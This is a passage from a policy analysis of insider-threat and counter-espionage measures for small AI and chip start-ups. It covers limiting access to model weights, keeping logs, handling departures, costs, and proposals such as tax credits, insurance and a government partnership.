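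Some official advice could push a small firm towards screening by background. The FBI's *Tips on How to Safeguard Your Company and Intellectual Property*, a checklist for new companies, describes several kinds of insider. One is a well-meaning employee whom an autocratic government coerces by threatening relatives or property. The example characteristic given for this kind is having family, friends or property in such a country. The checklist describes this person sympathetically, and most of its general warning signs concern conduct. But almost every immigrant from an autocratic country has that characteristic, and a busy founder may take it as a reason not to hire them.

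Such a rule would prevent very few thefts. Suppose 12 of the 40 employees come from country X and, as in the earlier example, X supplies 60% of thieves but 30% of staff. Replacing all 12 with people from elsewhere would prevent about one theft every 58 years. Cutting the number of people who can copy the weights from 40 to 5 would prevent one theft of the weights every 29 years, and the firm would keep its 12 engineers.

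Discrimination law also applies to small firms. Title VII covers only employers with 15 or more employees, but section 1324b covers national-origin discrimination by employers with four to 14.

### What a firm of 40 can do, in order

1. Put one person in charge and list the secrets. The FBI acknowledges that a full-time security chief may be too expensive for a start-up, but advises making one person or group responsible. That person lists the firm's weights, designs and unpublished results, where the copies are, and who can open them. Carlin recommended starting with the same list. It also has a legal use, because American law protects a trade secret only if its owner took reasonable measures to keep it secret, which is hard to show for files that nobody had identified.

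2. Cut the number of people with access. Five people might keep the power to copy the weights, with two of them needed to approve any copy, while everyone else uses the model through software that doesn't reveal them. A chip firm will find this harder because engineers open design files every day, but it can often give each engineer only the part of the design they work on. This takes little special skill, and 73% of British businesses already restrict administrator rights to particular users.

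3. Keep the logs, but read very little of them. A year of logs for 40 people takes up only about 10 gigabytes, so the firm can keep them for as long as privacy law allows. An outside provider should hold a copy that the firm's own administrator can't delete. The firm can limit alerts to a few events that would matter whoever caused them, such as an unapproved copy of the weights, a large upload to a personal account or someone switching off the logging. It doesn't need a baseline for any of these.

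4. Treat every departure the same way. Someone reviews what the person did with the listed files over the last 60 days, looks further back if anything seems wrong, and closes the accounts on the last day. The FBI warns that the risk of theft is higher around dismissals and suspensions, so in those cases the accounts should close immediately.

5. Give staff somewhere to report a concern. The founder shouldn't be the only option, since the concern may be about the founder. An independent director or an outside lawyer can take reports instead. The firm should also promise in writing that nobody will lose their job for reporting that a government has threatened their family. In a firm of 40, everyone will know whether it kept that promise.

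6. Find an outside contact before there is an emergency. Each local FBI office has a coordinator for private companies, and Carlin said regional offices will brief AI developers on the insider threats they face. A founder who begins to suspect an engineer on a Friday evening should already have the names of an investigator and an employment lawyer.

All this might cost about $64,000 in the first year. The list would take $7,200 of staff time, half a day a week from the person in charge would cost $28,800, and four hours on each of six departures would cost $3,600. Software would add $4,800, and an outside reviewer who spent two days a quarter on the logs, at $300 an hour, would add $19,200. The hours and the reviewer's rate are guesses, but even twice this total would be only 14% of the cost of a programme with three specialists.

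If narrower access lowers the yearly chance of weight theft from 4% to 0.5%, these measures pay for themselves when a theft would cost the firm more than about $1.8 million. The real reduction may be smaller, because a foreign intelligence service targeting the firm can approach one of the five people who still have access. The measures also do little to protect research ideas, which everyone in a firm of 40 is likely to hear from colleagues.

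### What outside help could add

Sharing specialists would probably be the easiest improvement, since nearly two thirds of small British businesses already use an outside security provider. If 20 firms of 40 people shared three specialists, each firm would pay $45,000 a year, or $1,125 per employee. The specialists would cover 800 staff and could expect a thief about every 15 months, compared with every 25 years at a single firm, so they would get some practice. They would also be independent of the people they monitor. However, they would know less about each firm's work, and a spy who recruited one of them could learn about all 20 companies. The rules for cleared contractors already let related companies share a programme, but unrelated start-ups would have to arrange this by contract.

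Lyons proposes a tax credit for spending on counter-espionage, so that security staff can win budget arguments with executives. At 30%, the credit would return about $460,000 of the $1.5 million that the firm of 3,000 spends, and $19,000 of the small firm's $64,000. A start-up with no profits may owe no income tax for the credit to reduce. Congress could solve this by letting small firms use the credit against payroll taxes, as some already can with the federal research credit. The credit would also need a strict definition of counter-espionage, or vendors would label ordinary security software as counter-espionage.

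His proposal for federally backed insurance follows the model of terrorism insurance, in which the government shares insurers' losses. Only companies with an adequate counter-espionage programme would qualify, and those with better security would pay lower premiums. This could help small firms if insurers told them what to do. An employee at a medium-sized British wholesale or retail business told DSIT's researchers that the business had bought cyber insurance mainly because "I'm just on my own" and could use professional advice.

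But an insurer would have to value the stolen secret, which companies struggle to do for their own accounts. The insurance would also cover only theft by foreign state actors, and a state's involvement can be very hard to prove. Prosecutors failed to prove it against Linwei Ding, so Google might have had no claim. A policy that paid a fixed sum towards investigation and legal costs, whoever was behind the theft, would be simpler and probably more useful to a firm of 40 people.

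To encourage companies to report thefts, Lyons would give them a share of the fines and other money the government recovers, and keep their reports confidential for 12 to 18 months. This might persuade a firm to report a theft it has already found, but it wouldn't pay for finding one, and the firm would receive its share only if the government recovered money.

INSA wants the government to publish a version of the cleared contractors' rulebook for companies without clearances, including an inspection checklist, and to help small firms pay for the work. A short guide would be useful even if it were voluntary, but making it compulsory without funding could hurt small firms. INSA cites a 2024 commission's finding that regulation and economic pressure had together cut the number of small businesses in the defence industry by 40% over ten years.

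Of the proposals, Feith's graduated partnership seems to suit start-ups best, because it begins with help and adds duties later. He points out that a start-up can become strategically important very quickly, for example when a prototype works, and calls this crossing a "counterintelligence threshold". The government has no systematic way of noticing, and may find out only when the company wins a defence contract or suffers a break-in. Under his plan, officials would identify such companies and offer them threat intelligence, a named contact, voluntary security assessments, and advice on insiders and foreign investors. Companies that received classified information or sensitive contracts could then face stronger obligations.

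Officials would have to keep their choices secret, because a foreign intelligence service could use a list of start-ups worth protecting to pick its targets. They would also need enough staff. DCSA spent $163.2 million on overseeing contractors in the 2025 fiscal year, or about $13,000 per site, and still missed most of its required inspections. At the same rate, a partnership with 1,000 start-ups would cost $13 million a year. This is a small sum for the federal government, but in 2023 DCSA asked for 436 more field staff to oversee the contractors it already had, and by September 2025 the Pentagon had adopted none of its proposals.
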